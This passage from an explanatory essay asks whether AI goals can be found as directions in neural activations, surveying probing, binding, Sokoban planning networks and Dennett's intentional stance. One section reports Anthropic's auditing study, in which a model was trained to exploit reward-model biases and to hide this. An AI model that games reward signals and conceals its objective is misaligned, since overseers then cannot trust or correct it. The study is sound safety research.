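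For this reason, the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that interpretability should aim to recover whole propositional attitudes. He distinguishes three things researchers could look for: concepts, the propositions they form, and the system's attitudes to those propositions. The concepts "kill" and "humans" can both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers does not require the system to have a mind or its contents to resemble sentences, so a thermostat's target temperature and a mouse's internal map both count.

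Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system, which would list an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the final goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the instrumental goal of making that move. The log would therefore include the belief that connects the two goals.

Existing methods are far from this, particularly for goals. Philosophers usually explain what an internal state represents by the information it carries, by how the system uses it, or by both. Probing relies mainly on information, which works for an Othello board because the researcher knows where the discs are and can label the examples. Researchers often have no independent record of a system's goals to use as labels. How the system uses a state is a better guide to its goals, since a system wants something, roughly, if it acts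 in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Probes can miss the structure of a proposition even when they target beliefs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for truth failed to generalise to negated statements.

### Multiplying roles by fillers

The linear picture has an answer to the binding problem, which goes back to work by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1990. The network multiplies each thing, or filler, by the role it plays, and adds up the products. Let "user" be (1, 0) and "company" be (0, 1), and let the roles "protector" and "protected" also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The product of a filler and a role contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other, so it has four entries. The sums for the two possible goals are now different,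 and in fact perpendicular:

| Goal | User × protector | User × protected | Company × protector | Company × protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the company protects the user | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the user protects the company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A structured goal can therefore be a single vector with its own direction. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (2022) studies a family of schemes that combine bound pairs into one vector.

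But a fixed direction can only be used to check one fixed fact about this vector. The direction (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 1 if the user is protected and 0 if not. To find out *who* is protected, we have to arrange the four numbers in a grid, with a row for each filler and a column for each role, and multiply the grid by the vector for "protected". For the first goal the result is (1, 0), the vector for "user". An agent that acts on goals about different people needs something like this more general operation, because it has to extract whoever it is supposed to protect and compare the result with the people it encounters. Both sides of that comparison can vary, so a weighted sum cannot compute it, just as it cannot compute a fly's turning signal from its heading and its goal.

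A separate direction for every combination of filler and role could avoid this for an agent with one goal, but not for an agent with two. With 10,000 fillers and two roles, there would be only 20,000 directions. Suppose an agent wants the company to protect the user and the user to protect the bank. The sum contains two protectors, the company and the user, and two protected parties, the user and the bank. An agent that wants the company to protect the bank and the user to protect themselves has the same sum. To keep the goals apart, the network needs a direction for each complete combination, and 10,000 fillers make about 100 million ordered pairs for "protect" alone.

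A layer might have room for that many directions if very few are active at once, but researchers would struggle to find them. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a sparse autoencoder might find features for "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is too rare. They call such undetected features dark matter.

They consider another scheme more natural for language models, in which the network applies a different matrix for each role and adds the results:

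r = Ax + By

Here x is the protector and y is the protected party. Each concept then has a separate direction for each role, and Wattenberg and Viégas call these directions echoes. A probe trained on examples where the user is always the protector would find the protector echo of "user", but the model's behaviour might depend more on the protected-party echo. This could be one reason why the best directions for probing and steering differ, although Wattenberg and Viégas present it as a hypothesis about idealised networks.

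### Reading a proposition from a language model

Language models seem to solve at least some binding problems without putting everything in one vector. When a model processes "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", it computes separate activations for each word. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) builds on earlier evidence that each activation is the sum of a vector for the word's meaning and a vector that acts like a tag. "Greg" and "nurse" have one pair of matching tags, and "Laura" and "physicist" have another.

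Feng and colleagues studied a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. To locate the tags, they erased the difference between two people's tags, so the model did no better than chance at matching each person to a country. They then looked for pairs of changes, one to a name's activations and one to a country's, that together made the model answer correctly again. The tags took up about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions. When they swapped this part of the activations between two names, the model swapped the two people's countries.

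Their propositional probes first use ordinary linear probes, each based on directions in activation space, to identify names, countries, foods and jobs. They then match each country, food or job to the name with the most similar tag, using a score that multiplies the two activations. On simple texts about two people, this method recovered all six facts correctly 97% of the time. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the figure fell to zero, although the linear probes still identified nearly every name, country, food and job. The directions for concepts were therefore not enough to recover who lived where.

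The probes were less reliable on harder texts, recovering all six facts in 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations. But when the model was told to always answer the opposite, the probes still recovered all the facts from the simple texts 98% of the time, compared with 7% for questioning the model.

This method could not yet distinguish who protects whom. It infers the relation from the type of word, so if "Peru" is paired with "Greg", it infers that Greg lives in Peru. But "user" and "company" could each be the protector, and the score for how well two tags match is the same in either order. The propositions are also facts from a text, which the model represents as true rather than as goals.

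A full description of a situation may not exist in any one activation, either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested language models on descriptions of boxes whose contents change, and found that the activations at the final word did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. If a model represented a complicated goal this way, a researcher would have to combine activations from several words to recover it.

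### Knowing about a bias and exploiting it

An experiment at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell a goal from knowledge with the same content. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. The first stage used documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. After this stage, the model exploited the biases about as often as the original Haiku did.

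The second stage trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. The model then began to exploit the other five too, along with biases newly described in its prompt. In one example, the prompt included an article about reward models' bias towards code blocks, and the model put an unnecessary code block in an answer about solar panels. It exploited such biases more when the articles attributed them to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians.

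This behaviour is good evidence that the goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly. That goal is relational, because the particular behaviours the model pursues depend on its current beliefs about reward models. Features for chocolate or code blocks would not capture the goal, because the model could stop including either in its responses if it learned that reward models had changed their preferences.

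Marks and colleagues define an objective by this kind of consistent behaviour in new situations, and do not require the model to represent it internally. But they also looked for a representation, using a sparse autoencoder. They found 83 features that were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in more than 90% of 100 ordinary chats. Two of these were for reward-model biases, and were active in 96% and 91% of the chats.

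These two features show that the model does more than store information about the biases, because that information was active when the model was about to answer questions on other subjects. But the features might still represent only what the model knows, just as a detective can keep a thief's goal in mind without sharing it.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this ambiguity clearer in a larger Llama model. It reports a feature that was active both when the model exploited many different biases, for example by recommending a film or giving a number needless decimal places, and when it read documents describing them. Sheshadri and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model connects its behaviour to what it learned about reward models. But the feature's activity alone doesn't show whether the model is pursuing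 a bias or reading about one. In the original Llama model, the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects.

The steering results in the original experiment were inconclusive. Changing the strength of the bias features strongly affected whether the model produced biased text, but for some biases, strengthening a feature made the biased text less likely. One would expect a direction for wanting to exploit biases to have the opposite effect, and Marks and colleagues do not know why this happened.

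The two training stages allow a better test. After the first stage, the model had learned about the biases but was not pursuing them. If the features were already active on the assistant's marker by then, they probably represent knowledge, but if they became active there only during the second stage, they are at least connected to the goal. A researcher could then switch them off and give the model an article about a new bias. If the features carry the goal, the model should still be able to describe the bias but no longer exploit it.

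## The view that a goal is a computation that searches or evaluates

A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the room's temperature with that number and turns on the heating if the room is colder. If the device's memory also contained the number 20 as part of a date, that copy would have no effect on the heating. The first 20 is a goal only because the thermostat uses it in the comparison. An engineer who could read every number in the memory but did not know how the device used them could not tell what temperature it would maintain.

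On the computational view, an agent's goal is the criterion that its mechanism for choosing actions uses to pick the ones that lead to a certain outcome. The criterion can be a stored number, as in the thermostat, or a function that scores positions, as in many chess programs. Either way, it is a goal because of its role in choosing actions. For example, an agent that avoids a doorway and an agent that heads for it both have to keep track of the doorway's location, but they use that information differently.

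### Behaviour and mechanism

Two agents can behave identically but choose their actions in different ways. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu explains this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols one at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts the string if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state.

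Suppose a machine must accept strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with 11 states, because at any 1 it can guess that this is the tenth symbol from the end and then count nine more. A deterministic automaton needs 1,024 states, one for each possible pattern of the last ten symbols. The two machines accept the same strings, so no test of their inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Xu calls a machine nondeterministic in its behaviour if a nondeterministic automaton is the simpler description of what it accepts, and nondeterministic in its mechanism if its internal transitions are actually nondeterministic.

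Xu applies the same distinction to goals. Shah's account concerns behaviour, since it says that an agent has a goal if the goal helps to predict what the agent does. According to Xu, an agent is goal-directed in its mechanism to the extent that we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The goal should be a fairly compact part of the mechanism, and the process should be able to achieve the goal in a broad range of environments.

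Xu conjectures that if goals are complicated enough and environments varied enough, an agent that behaves as if it had a goal will also represent that goal explicitly. The automata suggest that this may be because a list of habits for every situation grows quickly as situations become more varied, as it did with the 1,024 states, while a search procedure can stay the same size. But Xu leaves open how far an agent could get with a large collection of heuristics. A commenter on the post points out that a maze-solver with good rules of thumb and one that searches would behave identically only in the mazes where someone had tested them. Tests in unfamiliar environments can therefore tell us something about the mechanism, as changing the rules did for the two noughts-and-crosses programs.

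### A slot for the target

If a goal is separate from the process that pursues it, the process might have a slot for the goal, and a vector could fill that slot. The commuting agent's weights w fill such a slot. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes controlling AI systems through a slot of this kind. He assumes that a trained system will have an internal concept of something its designers would be happy for it to pursue, such as what the user intends, and that training will produce a general-purpose search process that can pursue many different targets. A researcher would find both and rewire the search to make the concept its target.

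Some agents have no slot that holds a goal. For example, two robots might deliver post to room 12 of an office building. The first has a map and a program that finds the shortest route to any room. Its destination is stored in memory, and changing that entry to room 30 sends it there. The second has only learned reflexes, such as turning left at the photocopier and right at the stairs, which together bring it to room 12 from anywhere in the building. Nothing in the second robot stands for room 12. To send it to room 30, an engineer would have to change the reflex at every junction where the routes to the two rooms differ. In a neural network, these reflexes would be spread through the weights, and no vector in activation space would contain the goal. The goal would be dispositional even while the robot was on its way to the room.

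Wentworth's evidence for general-purpose search comes from people. Within a couple of years, one person's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and running weekly online events. He is unlikely to have had a separate reflex for each of these tasks. Wentworth accepts that most people rely on habit most of the time, so a person whose search process had one fixed target would be very unlike a normal human.

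Much of the debate in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is about designs between the two robots. One example is A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. At each step, A* extends the route with the smallest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. Suppose a network ran A* in a maze and had learned an estimate of each square's distance from the north-east corner. If a researcher moved the target to the south-west corner but left the estimates unchanged, the search would still explore the north-east first. One commenter therefore objects that the researcher has to change the estimates too, and that it is unclear how to do this for a complicated goal.

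Wentworth replies that a system can calculate its estimates from the problem. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the target as its estimate. For a target at (9, 9), the estimate at square (6, 5) is 5. If the target moves to (6, 1), the same formula gives 4, so the researcher has to change only the target.

Another commenter doubts that the most capable systems will work this way, because specialised methods are much faster. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, combines search with heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win. Those heuristics would be of little use if the goal were to get as many pawns as possible, and Stockfish's table of solved endgames would be useless. Others reply that the systems they worry about must handle many kinds of task, so they cannot be as specialised as a chess engine.

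This disagreement affects whether a goal can be a direction. A single vector can contain the whole goal if the agent computes its heuristics from its target. But if training has built up heuristics for one target, part of the goal is in those heuristics, and the agent would pursue a new goal badly if only the vector in its slot were replaced. That vector may also be only an instrumental goal. A search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, such as finding a taxi to get to the airport, and Wentworth says a researcher should change only the target of the outermost search.

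All of this assumes we would recognise a search inside a network. *Searching for Search* warns that there may be many more kinds of search algorithm than the familiar examples suggest, and that researchers know little about which ones networks learn. The most detailed evidence comes from a network that plays a puzzle game.

### Arrows on a board

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. It can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays the game very well. It learns by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of the game or search algorithm. Yet it solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

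Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans in a network with three layers, each of which keeps a list of 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network goes through its layers three times per move. For each square, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever would, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off the square, if it ever would.

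The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, so they were detecting something the network had computed. They used only the 32 numbers for the square in question, and adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares barely helped.

When Bush and colleagues drew each prediction as an arrow on its square, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, an obvious route that a wall made impossible appeared first, and a longer one soon replaced it. In others, the arrows for a box switched from one target to another. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did, even though nothing on the board had changed.

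To test whether the agent acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the agent took the long route in 99% of the levels that tested its own movement, and pushed a box along the long route in 81% of the levels that tested box movement. With random vectors of similar length, the rates were 28% and 4%.

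Bush and colleagues counted a test as a success only if the agent also solved the level. The intervention therefore changed the agent's plan but not its goal. The agent still got all the boxes onto the targets, but by a route it would not otherwise have taken.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels, where a greedy agent would get stuck. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 moves in advance. When they changed the planned direction of a push, the agent followed the change 49% of the time on average. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. In most cases, once they stopped interfering with a bad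 plan, the agent formed a better one and followed it.

This resistance is some of the best evidence for the computational view. If the arrows were the goal, nothing would make the agent return to its old arrows instead of following the new ones. The agent seems to have a process that keeps rebuilding the plan and rejects pushes that would make the level unsolvable.

A probe that predicts which target the agent will fill next is closer to a probe for a goal, but it was much less effective. Changing its output changed the agent's behaviour as intended only 5% of the time on average, and 13% at best. This could mean the network does not use a representation of the next target. But the probe was also less accurate than the others, so it may have found the wrong direction.

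### How the network builds its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) found a simpler way to read the plan. Each of the 32 numbers for a square belongs to a channel, which has the same role at every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and identified 59 that they call path channels: 20 each stand for pushing a box in one direction, 10 each stand for the agent moving in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. Stopping the path channels from carrying information from one move to the next reduced the number of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%.

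The channels also worked better than probes for changing what the agent did:

| What the researchers changed | Success with a probe | Success with the channels |
|---|---|---|
| planned box pushes | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| planned moves of the agent | 20.7% | 53.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The figures for the agent's moves are lower partly because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

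The elements of the plan are therefore represented linearly. "Push right from here", for example, is one of the axes of a square's activation space. The plan, however, is an arrangement of these elements across the board. Every plan uses the same few directions, and plans differ in the squares where each direction is active. With five possible labels for each of 64 squares, there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible maps of box pushes, so the network could not have a separate direction for each map.

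The order of the pushes is also mostly implicit, and following the arrows recovers it. This would fail when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, so the network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel and copies it to a short-term channel once the first push is over.

Since the channels are easy to interpret, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the weights between them and work out how the plan forms. Some weights start short paths next to the boxes and the targets. Others extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 7. In an idealised version of the process, the channel for pushing right becomes active in this order:

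| Round | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | → | | | | | → | |
| second | → | → | | | → | → | |
| third | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The weights that extend a path also spread these negative values back along it, which erases the path starting from its dead end and lets an alternative grow. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive where a path had suddenly faded. The neighbouring part of the path then stopped fading 85% of the time in the long-term channels and 49% of the time in the short-term ones. In one level, the network planned a route straight through a wall.

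When two paths lead from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger path is active. Removing the weights that cause this left both paths active. Four other networks, trained separately, had similar channels and weights.

### A preference without a representation

Training penalized the agent slightly for each move, and it usually takes short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it does this because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, not because longer paths have weaker activations. They tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, that each needed two more squares. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

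So this agent prefers short routes, but the path channels do not represent route length. Because the preference comes from how fast the process runs, it would be very hard to find by looking for a direction that tracks route length.

The agent's main goal also depends on how its weights use a representation. Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, so the representation of "there is a target on this square" is close to being a direction. But a network could represent target squares for many reasons. The target squares are part of this agent's goal because its weights start box paths from them. With different weights downstream, the same activations could guide an agent that kept boxes away from the targets.

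In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense, because they could not find a value for each plan. In the later study, they found competing paths that are active at the same time, and argued that the strength of a path acts as its value. They concluded that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues an objective of its own through internal reasoning.

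That is a reasonable conclusion if search can be this rough. The strength of a path represents both what the agent plans to do and how good that plan is, and small biases in the weights break ties. The researchers also cannot yet explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

But the network is not the kind of search that Wentworth hopes to retarget. It accepts targets anywhere on the board, so it has something like a slot for where the boxes should go, but it has no obvious slot for a different kind of goal, such as lining the boxes up against a wall. To give it that goal, a researcher would probably have to change the weights that start and extend the paths. In this respect the network is between the robot with the map and the robot with the reflexes.

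### A goal that acts as a matrix

A network can also learn about goals by imitation. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained networks to predict the next action in recordings of agents that visit coloured squares in a certain order (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). Some of the agents moved around a small grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots whose joints the network had to control. The recordings did not include the agents' goals or any rewards.

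In the grid, each task was a sequence of subgoals drawn from four possible ones. A linear probe on the early layers identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time, little better than guessing. From the middle of the network onwards, probes were right about 50% of the time. Some errors are unavoidable, since an agent's first few steps may be consistent with several subgoals. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent got closer to it.

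Kobayashi and colleagues then tried to make the network pursue a chosen subgoal. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they changed the activation h to

h + Uh

where U is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. They trained a separate matrix for each subgoal and left the rest of the network unchanged. Because U multiplies h, the push depends on the situation.

A made-up network with two-dimensional activations shows why this could help. Let the first number be 1 if the blue square is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let the second be the agent's tendency to move right. A matrix for "go to blue" can add the first number to the second:

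| Situation | Activation | After adding the vector (0, 1) | After adding Uh |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue is to the right | (1, 0) | (1, 1), moves right | (1, 1), moves right |
| blue is to the left | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1), moves right | (−1, −1), moves left |

The vector means "go right", while the matrix means "go towards blue". Here the goal is a connection between what the agent perceives and what it does, as we would expect if goals are computations.

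However, the experiment doesn't show that a vector would have failed. If a network already has an activation that means "blue is the current subgoal", adding a fixed vector could switch it on, and later layers would then produce the matching behavior. A matrix can also have the same effect as adding a fixed vector if part of the activation is the same in every situation. Kobayashi and colleagues borrowed the matrix form from LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning language models, so their choice of method is not itself evidence about how the network stores goals.

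When the researchers switched the matrices on in the right order, the network completed new sequences of subgoals that were longer than any in its training data. This worked best in the middle of the network, although a probe could still read the subgoal near the end. By that point, the network has probably turned much of the subgoal into particular movements. The best way to read a subgoal was different from the best way to change it, as with probing and steering for truthfulness.

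These matrices required labels for the subgoals. In the next experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, which had to discover the subgoals by itself. At each step it proposes a short code of eight numbers, and another part of it turns the current code into a matrix U. A gate β, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old code to keep:

code = β × (proposed code) + (1 − β) × (previous code)

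The researchers trained the metacontroller to improve the main network's predictions and gave it each whole recording, including later events. Without labels, its gate learned to stay near 0 and jump towards 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoal. The result depended on training the main network first and then freezing it. When they trained both networks together, the gate usually opened once at the start and stayed shut after that. The subgoals therefore seem to come from what the main network had already learned about the agents.

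The codes also transferred to new situations, though less well. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that were active when the robot reached the blue square, and switched them on partway through other episodes. The robot then reached blue 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a sequence of squares that never occurred in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes came from random samples and were noisy, which may explain some of the failures.

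An agent can also learn efficiently by choosing codes instead of individual actions. In the hardest tasks, the agent got a reward only for completing a whole sequence. Sampling individual actions from the trained network's predictions succeeded about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress within a million episodes. Reinforcement learning that chose codes reached a high success rate because each choice committed the agent to a subgoal for many steps.

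These results favour the view that the agent runs a process that takes a subgoal as an input, rather than a set of fixed reflexes. A subgoal can be a short vector, and replacing that vector sends the agent somewhere else. But the vector's eight numbers mean "go to blue" only because one network turns them into a matrix and another turns the changed activations into movements. In this way they are like the random goal codes in Sakib and colleagues' maze experiments.

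The researchers also partly created the slot. They added the controllers and trained them on successful behaviour, so the controllers may contain some of the skill as well as the goal. In the robot's network, each matrix has 65,536 entries, compared with 256 for a steering vector. Before they added the controllers, the network represented a recorded agent's goal without pursuing it. A network that predicts actions can act on such a representation without further change if someone connects its predictions to the robot's legs.

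## The view that goals are attributed by observers and not stored inside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program said a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". The aim was a pattern in the moves that the program's calculations produced.

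Interpretationists think that an agent has a goal if attributing the goal to it predicts its behaviour well. On this view, the goal does not have to be stored in activation space, so a researcher who searches for it there may find nothing.

### Predicting from the outside

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The first applies the laws of physics to its parts. The second assumes that it works as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. The third, the intentional stance, treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants according to those beliefs. In chess, this often narrows a large number of legal moves to about half a dozen reasonable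 ones.

Dennett claims that a system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour in a great many cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the stance more weakly, as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. Dennett has also been more sceptical. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his later description of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although we cannot do without talking about them.

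One objection to this view is that it gives everything goals. A lectern, for example, does exactly what a rational agent would do if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. The same is true of the utility function that Shah constructs for a twitching robot.

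Goals can be attributed by observers without being a matter of opinion. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict from physics alone every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see him as an agent, they miss that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, so whether the intentional stance works doesn't depend on an observer's choice to adopt it.

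Dennett accepts that goals might also be stored inside. He separates the claim that behaviour has this pattern, which he considers beyond doubt, from the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it. He expects some version of the second claim to prove correct, but thinks only research can establish it. Interpretationism is therefore compatible with a direction in activation space that encodes a goal, though it implies that an agent could have the goal without such a direction.

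The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a related view by asking how someone could interpret a speaker whose language and beliefs are unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a speaker who says "Es regnet" when it is raining. An interpreter can conclude that the words mean "it is raining" only by assuming that the speaker believes it is. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should make the speaker's behaviour as intelligible as possible by assuming that the speaker is rational and has beliefs and desires much like ours. Inferring the concertgoer's goal from her choice of train requires a similar assumption about her beliefs.

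Some uncertainty remains even with charity. Davidson's teacher W. V. O. Quine imagined a speaker who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and since one is never present without the other, pointing at rabbits cannot show which one the speaker means. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

A realist about goals can accept all this as an account of how observers find out what an agent wants, but deny that it explains what wanting is. In the same way, doctors infer the presence of a virus from symptoms that are distinct from it. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* similarly argues that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports.

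### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and a piece of cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. They measure how well the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese predicts this behaviour.

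The hypothesis should allow for mice that make mistakes. For each level of success a mouse could have, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches this level while being as random as possible. They then pick the policy that best predicts the actual mouse, which here is the one that gets the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse's score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual choice, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

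0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

This score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. If the observer has no particular goal in mind, the score is the highest one found for any utility function in a chosen set.

Doubling the utilities or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged, as it should. But reversing the utilities also leaves it unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. The score therefore identifies a line in outcome space but not the agent's direction along it. The observer can determine the direction by checking whether the mouse does better or worse than chance.

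MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. If the concertgoer's train is stuck in a tunnel and she cannot get to the hall, her score for hearing the concert is zero, although she still wants to hear it. The score is therefore a poor definition of having a goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe it only as the evidence that a set of variables provides about an agent's goals, and they point out that an agent may have a goal even when this evidence is missing.

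They also prove a result about instrumental goals. If the woman's choices affect whether she hears the concert only by affecting whether she reaches the hall, she scores at least as high for reaching the hall as for hearing the concert. Her behaviour then cannot show that she wants to reach the hall only in order to hear the concert.

The result also depends on which variables the observer measures. Given a flexible enough set of utility functions, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about other things, such as where the agent ends up.

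### Which cheese?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Its example is a mouse that might want a particular piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. The paper asks whether the mouse would chase a replacement, whether it would go for cheese that it could eat only later, and which part it would choose if someone separated the cheese from its proteins. One can always add another condition like these to the description of a goal, and it is very hard to say when the agent's goal includes that condition.

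This problem arises in one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments. They widened the target area in a simulated grid from one square to as many as four. An agent that takes the best route goes to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares explains its behaviour better than its actual goal of reaching any square in the area. Similarly, a mouse that always eats the nearest cheese looks as if it wants that piece in particular.

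But experiments could answer many of the questions about the mouse. An observer can swap the cheese, feed the mouse beforehand, or block the way to the nearest piece. If the mouse ignores cheese after a meal of seeds, the goal "relief from hunger" predicts its behaviour better than "any cheese". The score depends on which variables the observer chooses, but given those variables, it depends on the mouse and not on the observer's opinion.

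Other questions may have no answer. Dennett describes a customer who asks for baked beans, and the waiter replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer wants beans, but no particular number of them. People often put their desires into words that are more exact than the desires themselves.

How specific an agent's goal is depends partly on how much the agent can do. Dennett points out that the mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its goal concerns temperature only because of what someone has attached it to. If engineers gave it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, the same mechanism could do very few other jobs, so its goal would be much more clearly about heating a room.

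Deciding how specifically to describe an agent's goal is as hard with a probe as it is from watching behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They argue from this example that an agent's internal states need not contain its whole goal, because the environment helps determine what the goal is. A researcher who trained a probe on such a mouse might label the resulting direction "cheese", and the label would fit every recorded case. Only a test with white cheese or a yellow block of wood would show the mistake.

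### A thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not directly encode goals, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

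The result has a simpler explanation. The order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary, and in a linear network so are their signs. These three small networks compute the same output from inputs x and y:

| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2x | 3y | first − second = 2x − 3y |
| units swapped | 3y | 2x | second − first = 2x − 3y |
| sign of the first unit reversed | −2x | 3y | −first − second = 2x − 3y |

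The weight from x to the first unit is 2, 0 or −2, although all three networks do the same thing in essentially the same way. If training starts from random weights, positive and negative versions are equally likely. Each of these weights therefore averages to zero over many networks, whatever the task, so a linear classifier learns nothing from them. A non-linear classifier could in principle combine the weights correctly, but it had at most 1,000 examples. Ten hidden units have more than 3.7 billion equivalent arrangements of order and sign.

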